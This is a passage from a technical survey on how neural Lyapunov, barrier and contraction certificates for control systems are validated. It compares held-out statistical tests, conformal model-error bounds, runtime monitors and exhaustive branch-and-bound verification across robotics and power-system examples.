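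The theorem covers every certificate in the family that meets a required margin, but the robot's training did not enforce that margin. The held-out test needs no margin, though its bound applies only to the certificate tested.

### Later times, other starts and the location of failures

A held-out test can detect only failures that occur during the recordings. For the cubic system, the earlier candidate that fails only where |x| is between 0.10 and 0.11 had a failure probability of about 90% over ten time units. If the recordings last half a time unit, most trajectories end before reaching this band, and only those that start where |x| is between 0.10 and 0.18 fail. The measured failure rate is then 8%, and adding more recordings of the same length would not bring it closer to 90%.

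The robot's recordings are also short, at 0.4 seconds, but V has time to settle within them. If the relaxed condition holds at every step, V's excess over 0.45, the level towards which the condition drives it, shrinks to about 0.001% of its initial value. The test does not show whether V stays near that level for the next ten seconds.

The bound is also specific to the distribution of starting conditions. The robot's test pushes were horizontal, like those in training, so the 1.11% figure does not apply to a twist or a push from above. On the UR5e, the bound applies only to motions that begin with the sampled velocities under the commands used for recording. The obstacle demonstrations used different commands, so the bound does not cover them, and their success is separate evidence from a few runs.

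Even within the sampled distribution, the failures may all lie close together. If pushes on the four-legged robot were equally likely to come from every horizontal direction, a bound of 1.11% would allow the certificate to fail for every push within a four-degree sector. Samari and colleagues describe this limitation as undesirable for some safety-critical applications, since the guarantee covers most cases instead of the whole state space. Plotting the roughly 81 failing test pushes by direction and strength would show whether they cluster, but an engineer who retrains in response must then collect a new test set.

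A full report would also include how far V fell short of its required decrease on these trajectories and whether the robot still returned to its standing position.

In Boffi and colleagues' maps of the Van der Pol oscillator, the regions of failure shrank towards the edge of the sampled disc with more data. One likely reason is that this oscillator never moves away from the origin, so many training trajectories pass through states near the centre, while only those that start at the edge visit the states there.

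The position of a violating region affects the result of a held-out test more than its area does. If the violations filled a ring 0.01 wide at the edge of the disc, which has radius 2, they would affect about 1% of uniformly distributed starts. A region of the same area around the target would affect nearly all trajectories long enough to reach it.

For the damped pendulum, Boffi and colleagues supplemented random tests by simulating a dense set of trajectories from the curve where V = 10 to check that none left the region inside that curve. This covers the boundary more evenly than random starts do, but still leaves gaps between neighbouring trajectories.

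## Guarantees when the controller or the dynamics change

Every bound so far, whether it comes from theory, a compression set or a held-out test, covers only new trajectories of the closed loop that produced the data. But engineers often learn a certificate to build a better controller, and that controller produces different trajectories. Trajectories also differ from the data if the machine wears, carries a heavier load or was simulated inaccurately.

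### A motor with an overload switch

For example, a machine with one state variable x might obey dx/dt = x + u while the input u is at most 1 in magnitude. Above that, an overload switch cuts off the motor, which leaves dx/dt = x. The engineer does not know about the switch. The current controller is u = −2x and the starting states are uniform on [−0.5, 0.5], so the input never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The closed loop is then dx/dt = −x, and V = x² decays at rate 2 along every trajectory.

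The engineer now wants V to decay at rate 6, so the smallest-input rule gives u = −4x. When |x| is above 0.25, the magnitude of this input exceeds 1 and the switch cuts off the motor. The state then moves away from the target, so the controller fails from half of all starting states.

More recordings of the old loop would not have revealed the switch, because none of its trajectories contains an input above 1. If no recording contains a failure, a thousand recordings bound the old loop's failure probability at 0.46% with 99% confidence, and a million bound it at 0.00046%. Both bounds are correct, but they apply only to the old loop.

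Fresh trajectories under the new controller can reveal its failures. The chance that 20 of them all start within 0.25 of the target is one in a million. If the engineer finalises the new controller and then records 459 trajectories without a failure, the held-out formula bounds its failure probability at 1% with 99% confidence. Other remedies need information that the old recordings lack, such as a limit on how much the new motion can differ from the old, or a model that is accurate for every input the new controller will use.

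### Certificates that tolerate changed dynamics

Zhang and colleagues look for a certificate that still holds if an adversary disturbs the system. The velocity becomes f(x) + δ, and they limit the disturbance δ in two ways:

- A norm-bounded disturbance has size at most ε at every moment, wherever the state is. It represents outside influences such as noise.
- A Lipschitz disturbance has size at most ε|x|, so it vanishes at the target. It represents errors in the model.

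(In this subsection, ε, γ and ρ have the meanings used in that paper, not their earlier ones.) A disturbance that never vanishes can keep the state from settling at the target, so the paper relaxes the decrease condition to dV/dt ≤ −ηV + ν, which brings V down to about ν/η. A starting state counts as a failure if at least one permitted disturbance breaks this condition.

Their main assumption is exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Take an undisturbed trajectory from x₀ and a disturbed one from y₀. At time t, the distance between them must be at most

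β|x₀ − y₀| e^(−ρt) + γ ∫ e^(−ρ(t−s)) |δₛ| ds, with the integral running from 0 to t.

The effects of the initial gap and of each past disturbance decay exponentially at rate ρ. If both trajectories start at the same state and the disturbance never exceeds ε, they stay within γε/ρ of each other. Contracting systems have this property. If the metric's eigenvalues lie between m₁ and m₂ and the contraction rate is α, then ρ = α and β = γ = √(m₂/m₁).

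The general bound on the failure probability depends on the square of the Rademacher complexity Rₙ, which is of order √(k/n) for a smooth family with k parameters. According to Zhang and colleagues, requiring robustness raises Rₙ by at most C/√n. For norm-bounded disturbances,

C = (G_q + ηG_V) γε/ρ + Bε + ν,

where B is the largest norm of V's gradient, and G_q and G_V again limit the steepness of ∇V·f and V. The first term accounts for the displacement of the trajectory, and Bε for the direct effect of the disturbance on dV/dt. With every other constant set to one, the main term of the bound rises from k/n to (√k + C)²/n. For a network with 600 weights and C = 1, that is an increase of about 8%.

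The proof of this step has a gap. It relies on a fact about adding one fixed function to every member of a family, but what the adversary adds to the violation function depends on V. The extra term may therefore grow with the number of parameters. The overall rate does not depend on this step, because a simpler lemma in the same paper shows that a bounded disturbance changes only the constant in front of √(k/n). Robustness may add more than C/√n to the bound, but the bound still falls roughly as k/n.

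For Lipschitz disturbances, the theorem also requires γε < ρ. These disturbances grow with distance from the target, so they become stronger as they push a trajectory outwards. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the system dx/dt = −ρx, for which γ = 1. If the adversary adds εx, the system becomes dx/dt = −(ρ − ε)x. The state still converges if ε < ρ, but more slowly, and it diverges exponentially if ε > ρ.

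In other systems the condition can be stricter than necessary. On the interval [−0.5, 0.5], the cubic system contracts at rate 0.25 under the metric M = 1. Raising the coefficient of x³ from 1 to c adds (c − 1)x³, whose magnitude on this interval is at most 0.25(c − 1)|x|. The condition therefore holds for c up to 2, but V = x² decreases on the whole interval for any c below 4.

A change of controller can also be treated as a disturbance equal to g(x) times the new input minus the old one. In the motor example, the old loop has ρ = γ = 1, but the new controller changes the velocity by 2|x|, which is more than the theorem allows. Even for a smaller change, the engineer would need a bound on its true size. Zhang and colleagues leave guarantees for controllers built from robust certificates to future work.

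### The disturbed pendulum

Zhang and colleagues compared two Lyapunov networks for the damped pendulum, both trained for a decay rate of 0.4. They trained the ordinary network with 500 passes over 1,000 undisturbed eight-second trajectories. For adversarial training, they split the 500 passes into five rounds. Between rounds, they simulated all 1,000 trajectories again with a Lipschitz disturbance along ∇V, the direction that raises V fastest at each instant. This disturbance may not be the worst over a whole trajectory, so the training only approximates the robust problem. It also needs a simulator that can apply the disturbance.

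They then drew 1,000 new starts and simulated four altered versions of the pendulum:

- with a disturbance along the gradient of the adversarially trained V
- with a disturbance pointing straight away from the target
- with the equations linearised around the target
- with the mass and length both 10% larger

At a decay rate of 0.4, the ordinary certificate failed on every trajectory in all four tests, while the adversarially trained one passed on every trajectory. The adversarially trained certificate held even though the change in mass and length destabilised the pendulum more than the disturbances used in training did.

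With the larger mass and length, small swings still die out at a rate of about 0.75, compared with 1 before, so the ordinary certificate's failures do not mean that the pendulum became unstable. The linearised test also suggests that this certificate had almost no margin even on the pendulum it was trained for. About 43 of 1,000 random starts lead only to swings below 0.2 radians, where the linearised pendulum's restoring force differs from the true one by less than 0.7%, and the certificate failed even on these.

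This is consistent with the hinge loss, which does not reward a margin. Part of the benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from the margin it adds. A comparison with an ordinary network trained with an explicit margin would separate the effect of the margin from the other effects of adversarial training.

### Putting a measured model error into the decrease condition

A robust certificate needs a limit on how far the real motion can depart from the assumed motion. Conformal prediction estimates such limits by ranking past errors. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* uses conformal prediction to design controllers from a learned model (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025).

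Let f̂(x, u) be the model's velocity and Δ the difference between the true velocity and f̂. The engineer records N calibration trajectories not used to fit the model, and takes the largest |Δ| along each as its error. Let δ now be the accepted failure probability. The conformal quantile q is the ⌈(1 − δ)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest error. With N = 99 and δ = 0.1, it is the 90th smallest. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is at most q with probability at least 1 − δ.

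The error affects V's rate of change most when it points along the gradient:

dV/dt = ∇V·f̂ + ∇V·Δ ≤ ∇V·f̂ + |∇V| |Δ|.

Hsu and Tsukamoto therefore require that every state has an input u for which

∇V·f̂(x, u) + cV(x) + |∇V(x)| q ≤ 0,

where c is the desired decay rate. They call a V with this property a conformally robust control Lyapunov function. Under such an input,

dV/dt ≤ −cV + |∇V| (|Δ| − q).

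If the model error stays below q along the trajectory, the last term is never positive, and V decays at rate c. The guarantee therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ up to time T, when the calibration trajectories end.

The theorem also requires a continuous controller, and no continuous controller can satisfy the condition all the way to the target. In one dimension, with f̂ = u and V = x², the condition requires an inward speed of at least q + c|x|/2 on both sides of the target, so the input would have to jump from +q to −q as the state crosses the target.

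A second theorem allows the condition to fall short. Hsu and Tsukamoto record another set of trajectories under the new controller, and use a second quantile q₂ to limit the largest shortfall along a trajectory. V then stays below

V(x(0)) e^(−ct) + (q₂/c)(1 − e^(−ct)),

so the theorem guarantees that V approaches a level of at most q₂/c, though not zero. The two accepted failure probabilities add up.

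### What more calibration data does

The probability that a new trajectory's error is at most q is called the coverage. For any particular calibration set it is a fixed number, which varies from set to set according to a beta distribution. For δ = 0.1:

| Calibration trajectories | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 9.0 points | 23% |
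| 99 | 90% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 999 | 90% | 0.9 points | Less than 0.001% |

More calibration data brings q closer to the true 90th percentile of the error, so coverage settles at 90%. An engineer who wants 99% has to choose δ = 0.01, which gives a larger q and a condition that is harder to satisfy. The bounds for learned certificates, by contrast, fall towards zero as the number of trajectories grows. Extra data can also be used to fit a better model, which lowers q at the same coverage.

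### Four benchmarks

Hsu and Tsukamoto tested the method on four simulated systems, using models fitted by sparse regression. Two tests concern stability and two concern safety. The safety tests use control barrier functions, and the same term |∇h| q tightens the condition on the barrier function h.

| System | Property | T | δ | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Stability | 5 s | 0.1 | 0.196 |
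| Car following another car | Safe distance | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.102 |
| Car steering around an obstacle | No collision | 10 s | 0.1 | 0.554 |
| Cart balancing a pole | Stability | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.144 |

The values of q are not comparable between systems, because the states have different units. For the car steering around an obstacle, 0.554 is a large error, since the car moves at only 1 metre per second. In the last two tests, neural networks represented the certificates, and the training loss included q.

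In all four systems, controllers designed with q kept the required property, while controllers designed without it violated it. Hsu and Tsukamoto simulated 30 runs each for the pendulum and the car following another car. Thirty runs without a failure show with 99% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 14%, which is not enough to support the accepted failure probabilities of 10% and 5%. The 100 runs for the cart and pole lower this bound to 4.5%, just enough to support the accepted 5%.

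### When the controller depends on its own calibration

The coverage guarantee requires the new trajectory's model error to be exchangeable with the calibration errors. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume this, and they allow different runs to use different controllers. But the new trajectory comes from the controller designed with q, while the calibration trajectories come from controllers chosen before q existed. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) describe a circular problem in which q determines the controller, the controller determines the trajectories, and the trajectories determine the errors used to compute q. They conclude that the guarantee holds only for a controller fixed in advance.

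In their counterexample, the model is dx/dt = u, the true dynamics are dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, and the state must stay at or above zero. The calibration runs start uniformly on [0, 1] and apply the constant input −0.3 for two seconds. The true state rises in every run, so all are safe. The model's error is (2 + x)|u|, and its 90th percentile is about 1.34. This is the exact percentile, so more calibration data would not change it.

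A controller designed to withstand a model error of 1.34 applies the input 1.34 − 0.5x. This input pushes the state up in the model but down in reality. Every run becomes unsafe within 1.2 seconds. The stronger input also increases the model error, which is at least 2.5 at the start of every run.

One possible remedy is to give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such weighted methods are little used in practice because the quantities they need are hard to evaluate, especially in high dimensions. Weighting would not help in the counterexample, because the largest calibration error, about 1.39, is well below the smallest error under the new conditions.

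### Recalibrating after each change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead change the controller in small steps and collect new trajectories after each step. They developed this approach in an earlier paper, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), for a car driving among pedestrians who react to its plan.

Let r be the margin in the current controller, which takes the place of q in the decrease condition. In each round they run this controller, compute a new quantile q and choose the next margin r′ to satisfy

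r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The constant κ limits how much the model error along a run can grow per unit change in the margin. For example, with κ = 0.3, r = 2.75 and q = 2.3, the smallest valid r′ is about 2.40. Each new controller then has a guarantee before its first run, which holds with a stated confidence over the previous round's calibration data.

The main weakness is κ. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues can derive it from Lipschitz constants, but the result grows exponentially with the length of a run. They mention that it could instead be estimated from data. In their simulated maze, runs last 12 seconds and the basic controller steers towards the goal with a gain of 0.6. Under the worst-case formula, the distance between two trajectories can then be more than 2,000 times the difference between their controllers. The experiment uses κ = 0.3, which such a calculation could not justify, so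 its formal guarantee holds only if 0.3 is large enough.

In the maze, a point has to pass 17 round obstacles. Each of 20 rounds used 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs, and the target was 90% coverage. The last round gave these results:

| Margin | Value | Coverage | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated each round, without κ | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
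| Recalibrated each round, with κ | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Calibrating once left coverage far below 90%, so the new controller changed the distribution of errors. This caused no collisions, because a run can stay safe even when the error exceeds the margin. A stricter quantile is a more likely cause of the difference between the last two rows. To reach its 95% confidence, the full method uses the 198th smallest of 200 errors, whereas the usual conformal rule would use the 181st. The allowance for the next change probably does not explain the difference, since it shrinks to zero once the margin settles.

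On an inverted pendulum like that of Hsu and Tsukamoto, with a simpler model, recalibration made little difference. All three margins were about 0.53, and every test run was stable, compared with 36% of runs without a margin. On a simulated quadcopter, a margin calibrated once was so large that the vehicle got stuck on the way to its goal. Recalibration reduced the margin enough for the vehicle to get through.

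### Sampling states of a learned motion

Changing the controller changes which states a machine visits. An engineer can avoid this change of distribution by checking randomly drawn states instead of states the machine visits, if the velocity under the new controller can be computed at any state. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (Binny, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of check for robot arms that learn movements from demonstrations.

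One method jointly trains a network that gives the velocity the robot should follow at each position and two others that serve as a Lyapunov function and a barrier function for that motion. Training adds counterexamples until a random search finds none. The method then samples new positions and calculates the worst violation of the five certificate conditions at each. If the appropriate conformal quantile of these values is at most zero, then with confidence of at least 99%, the conditions hold at 99% or more of the positions in the workspace. If no sampled position violates them, 459 positions are enough, as in a held-out test.

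Because 1% of positions may violate the conditions, most trajectories could still fail, as with other guarantees for randomly drawn states. In the two-dimensional tests, 1% of the workspace is enough to fill a disc of radius 0.11 around the target, which every converging trajectory has to enter. Binny and colleagues describe safe motion within the barrier's region as formally guaranteed, which is too strong given these possible violations. They acknowledge that the stability guarantee is statistical and local, and that the region from which the robot converges is unknown. The stability guarantee also applies to the planned motion, which the physical arm follows only approximately.

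In return, the method from Binny and colleagues handles cases that an earlier polynomial method cannot. The polynomial method proves stability from every starting point, but it gave no satisfactory result when the demonstrations passed through an obstacle. Binny and colleagues used such demonstrations to learn motions that looked safe, and also tested their method on a physical Franka arm.

### Checking the certificate while the machine runs

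A machine visits only a small part of its state space, so it may be enough to check the certificate just ahead of the current state. Covering a six-dimensional region with a grid of 100 points per dimension requires checking 10¹² points, whereas a path as long as one side of the region requires about 100. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) base a monitor on this idea in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*.

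Each time the monitor observes the state, it works in two steps:

1. It uses a model and the limits on the input to compute a set containing every state the machine could reach within a short time.
2. It checks whether the certificate's condition holds throughout the relevant part of this set. If not, it issues a warning, and a backup controller can take over.

As long as the monitor gives no warning, the condition holds along the actual trajectory for at least the next h seconds. This guarantee is deterministic, and it remains valid when the controller changes because the monitor uses only the input limits, not the controller. It requires the model to cover the true motion. In the motor example, a model without the overload switch would predict the wrong set of reachable states.

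Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite, with six state variables and barrier functions made of ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small pieces of the state space, so the monitor can check one piece at a time by solving linear inequalities. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a conventional verifier had not finished after two hours. The monitor gave warnings on five of 323 runs with a four-second lookahead and on 164 with a 20-second lookahead. The verifier had shown that a larger network with 16 layers was invalid, but the monitor found no problem on 142 runs, even with a 20-second lookahead. An invalid certificate can still be valid on the states that a particular run reaches.

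A longer horizon gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms, because the computed set includes states that the machine never reaches. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. But the guarantee requires every check to finish on time, and checks take longer near the edge of the certified region, where the monitor has to examine more pieces. A warning there may also come too late for the backup controller to keep the satellite safe.

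## Exhaustive verification with a known model

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor checks a certificate only along the path a machine is about to take. When engineers have equations for the closed loop, a computer can check an entire region before the machine runs. Because a region contains infinitely many states, the computer calculates a bound on the certificate's condition that covers every state in a box at once, rather than testing states individually.

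### Bounding the condition over a box

For the cubic system dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², the condition is dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²) < 0. In the box [0.5, 0.6], x² is at least 0.25 and 1 − x² is at least 0.64. So dV/dt is at most −2 × 0.25 × 0.64 = −0.32, and V decreases at every state in the box. The true maximum is −0.375; the bound is looser because it combines the smallest value of x², at x = 0.5, with the smallest value of 1 − x², at x = 0.6.

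In the box [0.9, 1.05], 1 − x² can be as low as −0.1025, and the same method gives an upper bound of 0.226. A positive bound does not prove a violation, since the bound may be loose. The computer therefore halves the box, then halves any part it cannot decide:

| Box | Lower bound on dV/dt | Upper bound on dV/dt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 0.975] | −0.361 | −0.080 | V decreases everywhere |
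| [0.975, 1.0125] | −0.101 | 0.052 | Undecided, so split again |
| [1.0125, 1.05] | 0.052 | 0.226 | V increases everywhere |

The middle box contains x = 1, where dV/dt changes sign, so some piece of it stays undecided no matter how many times the computer splits it. In practice the program stops at a preset limit, and the engineer tries a smaller region. This procedure is called branch and bound.

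### The gap around the target

At the target, dV/dt is zero, so no box that contains the target can have a negative upper bound. The boxes [0.05, 0.1], [0.025, 0.05] and so on all pass, but it would take infinitely many of them to reach zero. For V = x², a short proof by hand covers the remaining points near zero. For a neural network, the bounds near the target are rarely tight enough, so verifiers leave out a small set around the target.

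If this set is a ball, a trajectory that enters it may leave again before settling. Li and colleagues instead leave out a set V ≤ c₁ and prove that V decreases wherever it lies between c₁ and a larger value c₂, so a trajectory that reaches the inner set cannot leave it.

The continuous-time contraction condition has no such gap. For the cubic system with the metric M = 1, it requires −1 + 3x² ≤ −α, and the left-hand side is −1 at the target. A verifier can therefore check boxes at the target in the same way as any others.

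### Solvers and tighter bounds

Early work on neural certificates, including that of Chang and colleagues, mostly used solvers for logical constraints, such as dReal, which search the region for violations and can prove that it contains none.

ReLU networks allow another exact formulation, because each neuron is either off or linear. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) encodes each ReLU with mixed-integer linear constraints, in which a binary variable can record whether the neuron is on. The dynamics are not piecewise linear, so the method bounds them between two linear functions in each box.

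These constraints need a range for every neuron's input, which interval bound propagation provides. For a layer with weights W and biases b, if the inputs lie within r of the centre γ, then the outputs before activation lie within |W|r of Wγ + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

Interval methods lose accuracy when a variable appears more than once, because they treat each appearance as a separate variable. Writing the cubic system's condition as −2x² + 2x⁴ raises the bound on [0.5, 0.6] from −0.32 to −0.24, although the function is the same.

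Linear bound propagation reduces this loss by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the original input. For example, in ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, intervals put the first term between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so they put the difference between −1 and 2. With linear bounds, the first term equals x + 1 and the second lies between x and (x + 1)/2. Subtracting these bounds from x + 1 puts the difference between 0 and 1, its true range. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this method with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

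α,β-CROWN can be much faster than dReal. For a two-dimensional Van der Pol oscillator, verification took Li and colleagues 39,265 seconds (nearly 11 hours) with dReal and 3.9 seconds with α,β-CROWN. They first had to extend α,β-CROWN to bound the derivatives in ∇V·f. For their cart-pole system, α,β-CROWN took about 21 hours, and dReal returned no result.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, obtain tighter bounds from slopes and curvatures. Their verifier evaluates a function at the centre of a box, adds the largest change that its slope there allows, and adds an allowance for curvature. On [0.5, 0.6], this gives an upper bound of −0.373 on the cubic system's dV/dt, whose true maximum is −0.375. The method needs a limit on the curvature of V, which they derive from the weights of a network whose steepness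 is limited by design.

With n state variables and a required precision δ, the worst-case number of boxes grows as (1/δ)ⁿ when the bounds use only a Lipschitz constant. When the bounds use slopes and curvature, it grows as (1/δ)^(n/2), which is still exponential in n.

Contraction metrics add a difficulty because the condition must hold in every direction. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, first bound each entry of the matrix in the contraction condition. With ten state variables, setting each of the 100 entries to its lower or upper limit gives more than 10³⁰ matrices to check, but they use a known theorem to reduce this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They also rearrange the condition so that fewer terms repeat, which in their one-dimensional example lowers the upper bound from 1.5 to 0, just enough to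 prove contraction.

### Returning counterexamples to training

When a check fails, the failing states can be added to the training data, as in Chang and colleagues' method. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* uses gradient search to find these states, enlarges the region in ten steps during training, and runs the verifier only at the end.

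A failed verification may mean only that the bounds are too loose, in which case retraining can be futile. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, studied this problem on a polynomial system with two state variables. The verifier was a grid check like that of Richards and colleagues, which requires a larger margin when the grid is coarser or the condition's Lipschitz constant is larger. The results of 20 runs depended strongly on the grid:

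- **121 × 121 points, training margin fixed at 0.05:** 19 runs stalled. Once a metric meets the training margin, its loss is zero and new training points change nothing, even if the verifier requires a larger margin.
- **121 × 121 points, training margin raised after each rejection:** all 20 runs diverged. The metrics changed so that the Lipschitz bound grew, by a factor of up to 9.9 million, and the required margin grew with it.
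- **2,001 × 2,001 points, training margin raised when necessary:** 19 runs produced a certified metric, typically after two rounds of retraining.

Refining the grid therefore helped, but making the training target more demanding did not. Branch and bound, which uses boxes of varying size, took less computation than the grid check. For one finished metric, the grid check evaluated about four million points in 3.2 seconds, while branch and bound needed 121 boxes and 0.12 seconds.

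Preciado also tested whether counterexamples improved training, using a model of two connected power generators. The same training loss produced certified metrics in all 20 runs on the smallest of three regions and in none on the two larger ones, with or without counterexamples. When the verifier could use eight times as many boxes, two of the metrics trained with counterexamples passed on the middle region, and none of the others did. This is weak evidence that counterexamples help, and it shows that a certificate can be valid even when the verifier's result is undecided.

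Harapanahalli and colleagues avoid the mismatch between training and verification by minimising the verifier's bound during training. When their loss reaches zero, the region is certified. The bound must be differentiable and computed at every training step.

### Verified systems and run times

The 2025 work on discrete-time metrics used α,β-CROWN to compare pairs of neighbouring states before and after one time step. This needs no derivatives of the dynamics, so it also works for ReLU controllers. In three systems without a neural controller, the learned metric covered 93% to 100% of the previously verified region of attraction, while a constant metric covered 14% to 34%. For a pendulum with a neural controller, the learned metric covered 89%, and a constant metric gave no useful region.

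*Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* does not explain how the verifier handled arbitrarily small gaps between two states, although the theorem needs the condition to hold for them. When the gap is zero, both sides of the condition are zero whatever the metric, so the difficulty that a Lyapunov function has at the target arises here at every state.

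Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller and a metric together for a quadrotor with ten state variables. The certified box allows positions up to 10 metres from the centre and speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and tilts up to 22.5 degrees. Training and certification took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. Certification required dividing the box along only the two tilt angles, into 100 parts. One likely reason is that only the thrust and these two angles enter the quadrotor's equations nonlinearly.

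Trajectories can leave this box, and in simulation some did before returning. The tracking guarantee requires a tube around the reference to fit inside the box. For a quadrotor hovering at the centre, the paper's simplest estimate guarantees convergence only from states within about 0.06 of the reference, in mixed units of metres, radians and their rates. The metric itself may justify a larger tube, but that is hard to compute. The method does not yet limit the control inputs.

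Wei and colleagues trained Lyapunov functions and controllers to tolerate bounded disturbances, so they proved convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target. For the inverted pendulum, the region where convergence was proved covered 72% to 75% of the box they considered, compared with 23% for LQR and 29% for Chang and colleagues' method. For a system with three state variables, it covered about 40%, compared with 0.1% for LQR and 2.6% for Chang and colleagues' method.

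Wei and colleagues' verification time rose steeply with the number of state variables, from 0.7 seconds for the pendulum to 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. Larger networks also took longer to verify. On the cart and pole, going from two layers to four raised the time from 13 to 78 seconds. Li and colleagues needed 21 hours for their cart and pole, but their regions were much larger, with an average volume of about 306, compared with about 0.5 for the region from Wei and colleagues.

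| Source | System | State variables | Verified region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* | Two-generator power system | 2 | All of the known region of attraction | 62 s |
| The same | Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 89% of the known region of attraction | 5.8 h |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | The whole box, though trajectories can leave it | 644 s, with training |
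| Wei and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | 5.4% of the box | 13 s |
| Wei and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Part of a box with tilts up to 0.3 radians | 8.4 min |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | Part of a box with joint angles up to about 0.5 radians | 9.5 h |
| Preciado | Two-generator power system | 2 | A box of half-width 0.25 | Under 0.1 s |
| Preciado | Polynomial system | 3 | A box of half-width 1, in 11 of 20 runs | About 10,000 boxes |

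The times for Wei and colleagues are for the decrease condition with two-layer networks.

A learned metric is not always necessary. Preciado found two constant matrices by hand, one that certifies the small power-system box and one that certifies the two-dimensional polynomial system.

### Proofs compared with sampled trajectories

If the proof completes, the probability of failure inside the region is zero. This holds for any distribution of starting states and for as long as trajectories stay inside the region. The proof also rules out failing areas too small for random sampling to find, because any box that overlaps one would fail the check.

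A proof takes more computation as the number of state variables grows, whereas a held-out test needs no more trajectories. Preciado estimated that, if the ratio of the metric's margin to its Lipschitz constant stayed the same, an even grid would need about 250,000 points in two dimensions, 2.4 × 10¹¹ in four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ in six. For their planar quadrotor with six state variables, Li and colleagues spent 58 hours proving that trajectories cannot leave one region. They checked a thin band at the region's edge and did not prove convergence.

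Numerical details can also weaken a proof. Preciado rounds every calculation in the safe direction, so rounding errors cannot turn a failure into a pass. The program from Wei and colleagues also reports success when its upper and lower bounds on the worst case are within 10⁻⁶ of each other. For the cart and pole, the quadrotor and the arm, the decrease they require at the edge of the excluded ball is smaller than 10⁻⁶, so a run that stopped for this reason would not strictly prove that V decreases there.

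The larger limitation is that the proof applies only to the model. The discrete-time metrics, for example, are proved for a simple approximation of the original equations that advances in steps of 0.05. Recorded trajectories of a physical machine include the effects of friction, delays and wear, even if no one has modelled them.

### From a learned model to the real system

A certificate for a learned model can still hold for the real system if its margin is large enough to cover the model's error. For Lyapunov functions, Wei and colleagues add an allowance for this error to the decrease condition, much as Hsu and Tsukamoto do, and remark that the guarantee is only as strong as the bound on the error.

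For a contraction metric, the slope of the error matters as well. Let the true velocity be f + d, where f is the model. Throughout the region, let δ₀ bound the size of d and δ₁ the size of its derivative matrix. Suppose a verifier has proved that the contraction condition holds with margin η in every direction. Preciado shows that the real system contracts under the same metric if

η > μ₁δ₀ + 2bδ₁,

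where b is an upper limit on the eigenvalues of M, and μ₁ limits how quickly M changes from state to state. The first term arises because the error carries the state through the metric at a different velocity. The second accounts for the change in how the motion stretches or squeezes gaps.

In the cubic system with M = 1, μ₁ is 0 and b is 1. For |x| ≤ 0.5 and a required rate of 0.1, the margin η is 0.3, so the condition becomes δ₁ < 0.15. If the true coefficient of x³ is c instead of 1, the slope of the error is at most 0.75(c − 1), and the certificate transfers for any c from 1 up to 1.2. This limit is exact, because beyond 1.2 the system no longer contracts at rate 0.1 throughout the interval. In higher dimensions the test can be conservative. In one of Preciado's examples, the contraction condition still held at every sampled state when the error was four times the permitted size.

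Preciado also tested the transfer with a model fitted to 300 noiseless samples from 12 trajectories. The model matched the estimated velocities to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, but its true error reached about 5 × 10⁻⁴. The velocities were estimated from the difference between positions 0.01 time units before and after each sample, which introduced a small systematic error that the model reproduced almost perfectly. The certificate still transferred, but the true error used up about 95% of the margin, mostly through its slope. Preciado could calculate the true error only because the test system's equations were known.

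Even exact velocity measurements would not be enough, because they constrain the error only at the sampled states. Suppose the error is 0.001 sin(2000πx) and the samples lie at multiples of 0.001. The model fits every sample exactly, and its error never exceeds 0.001, but the slope of the error reaches 6.3. In the cubic example, this is more than 40 times the largest slope the certificate allows. More closely spaced samples would reveal this error but not a faster oscillation.

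A bound over the whole region therefore needs information beyond the samples. If physics limits the derivatives of the true system, adding that limit to the model's gives a value for δ₁, though often a large one. A Lipschitz constant for the error can limit its size between samples. Conformal prediction can bound the error along most new trajectories, but not at every state in the region.

Without such a bound, the proof concerns only the learned model. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) requires verifiers to prove Lyapunov stability for a neural network that approximates a planar quadrotor, but a successful proof does not establish that the quadrotor itself is stable.
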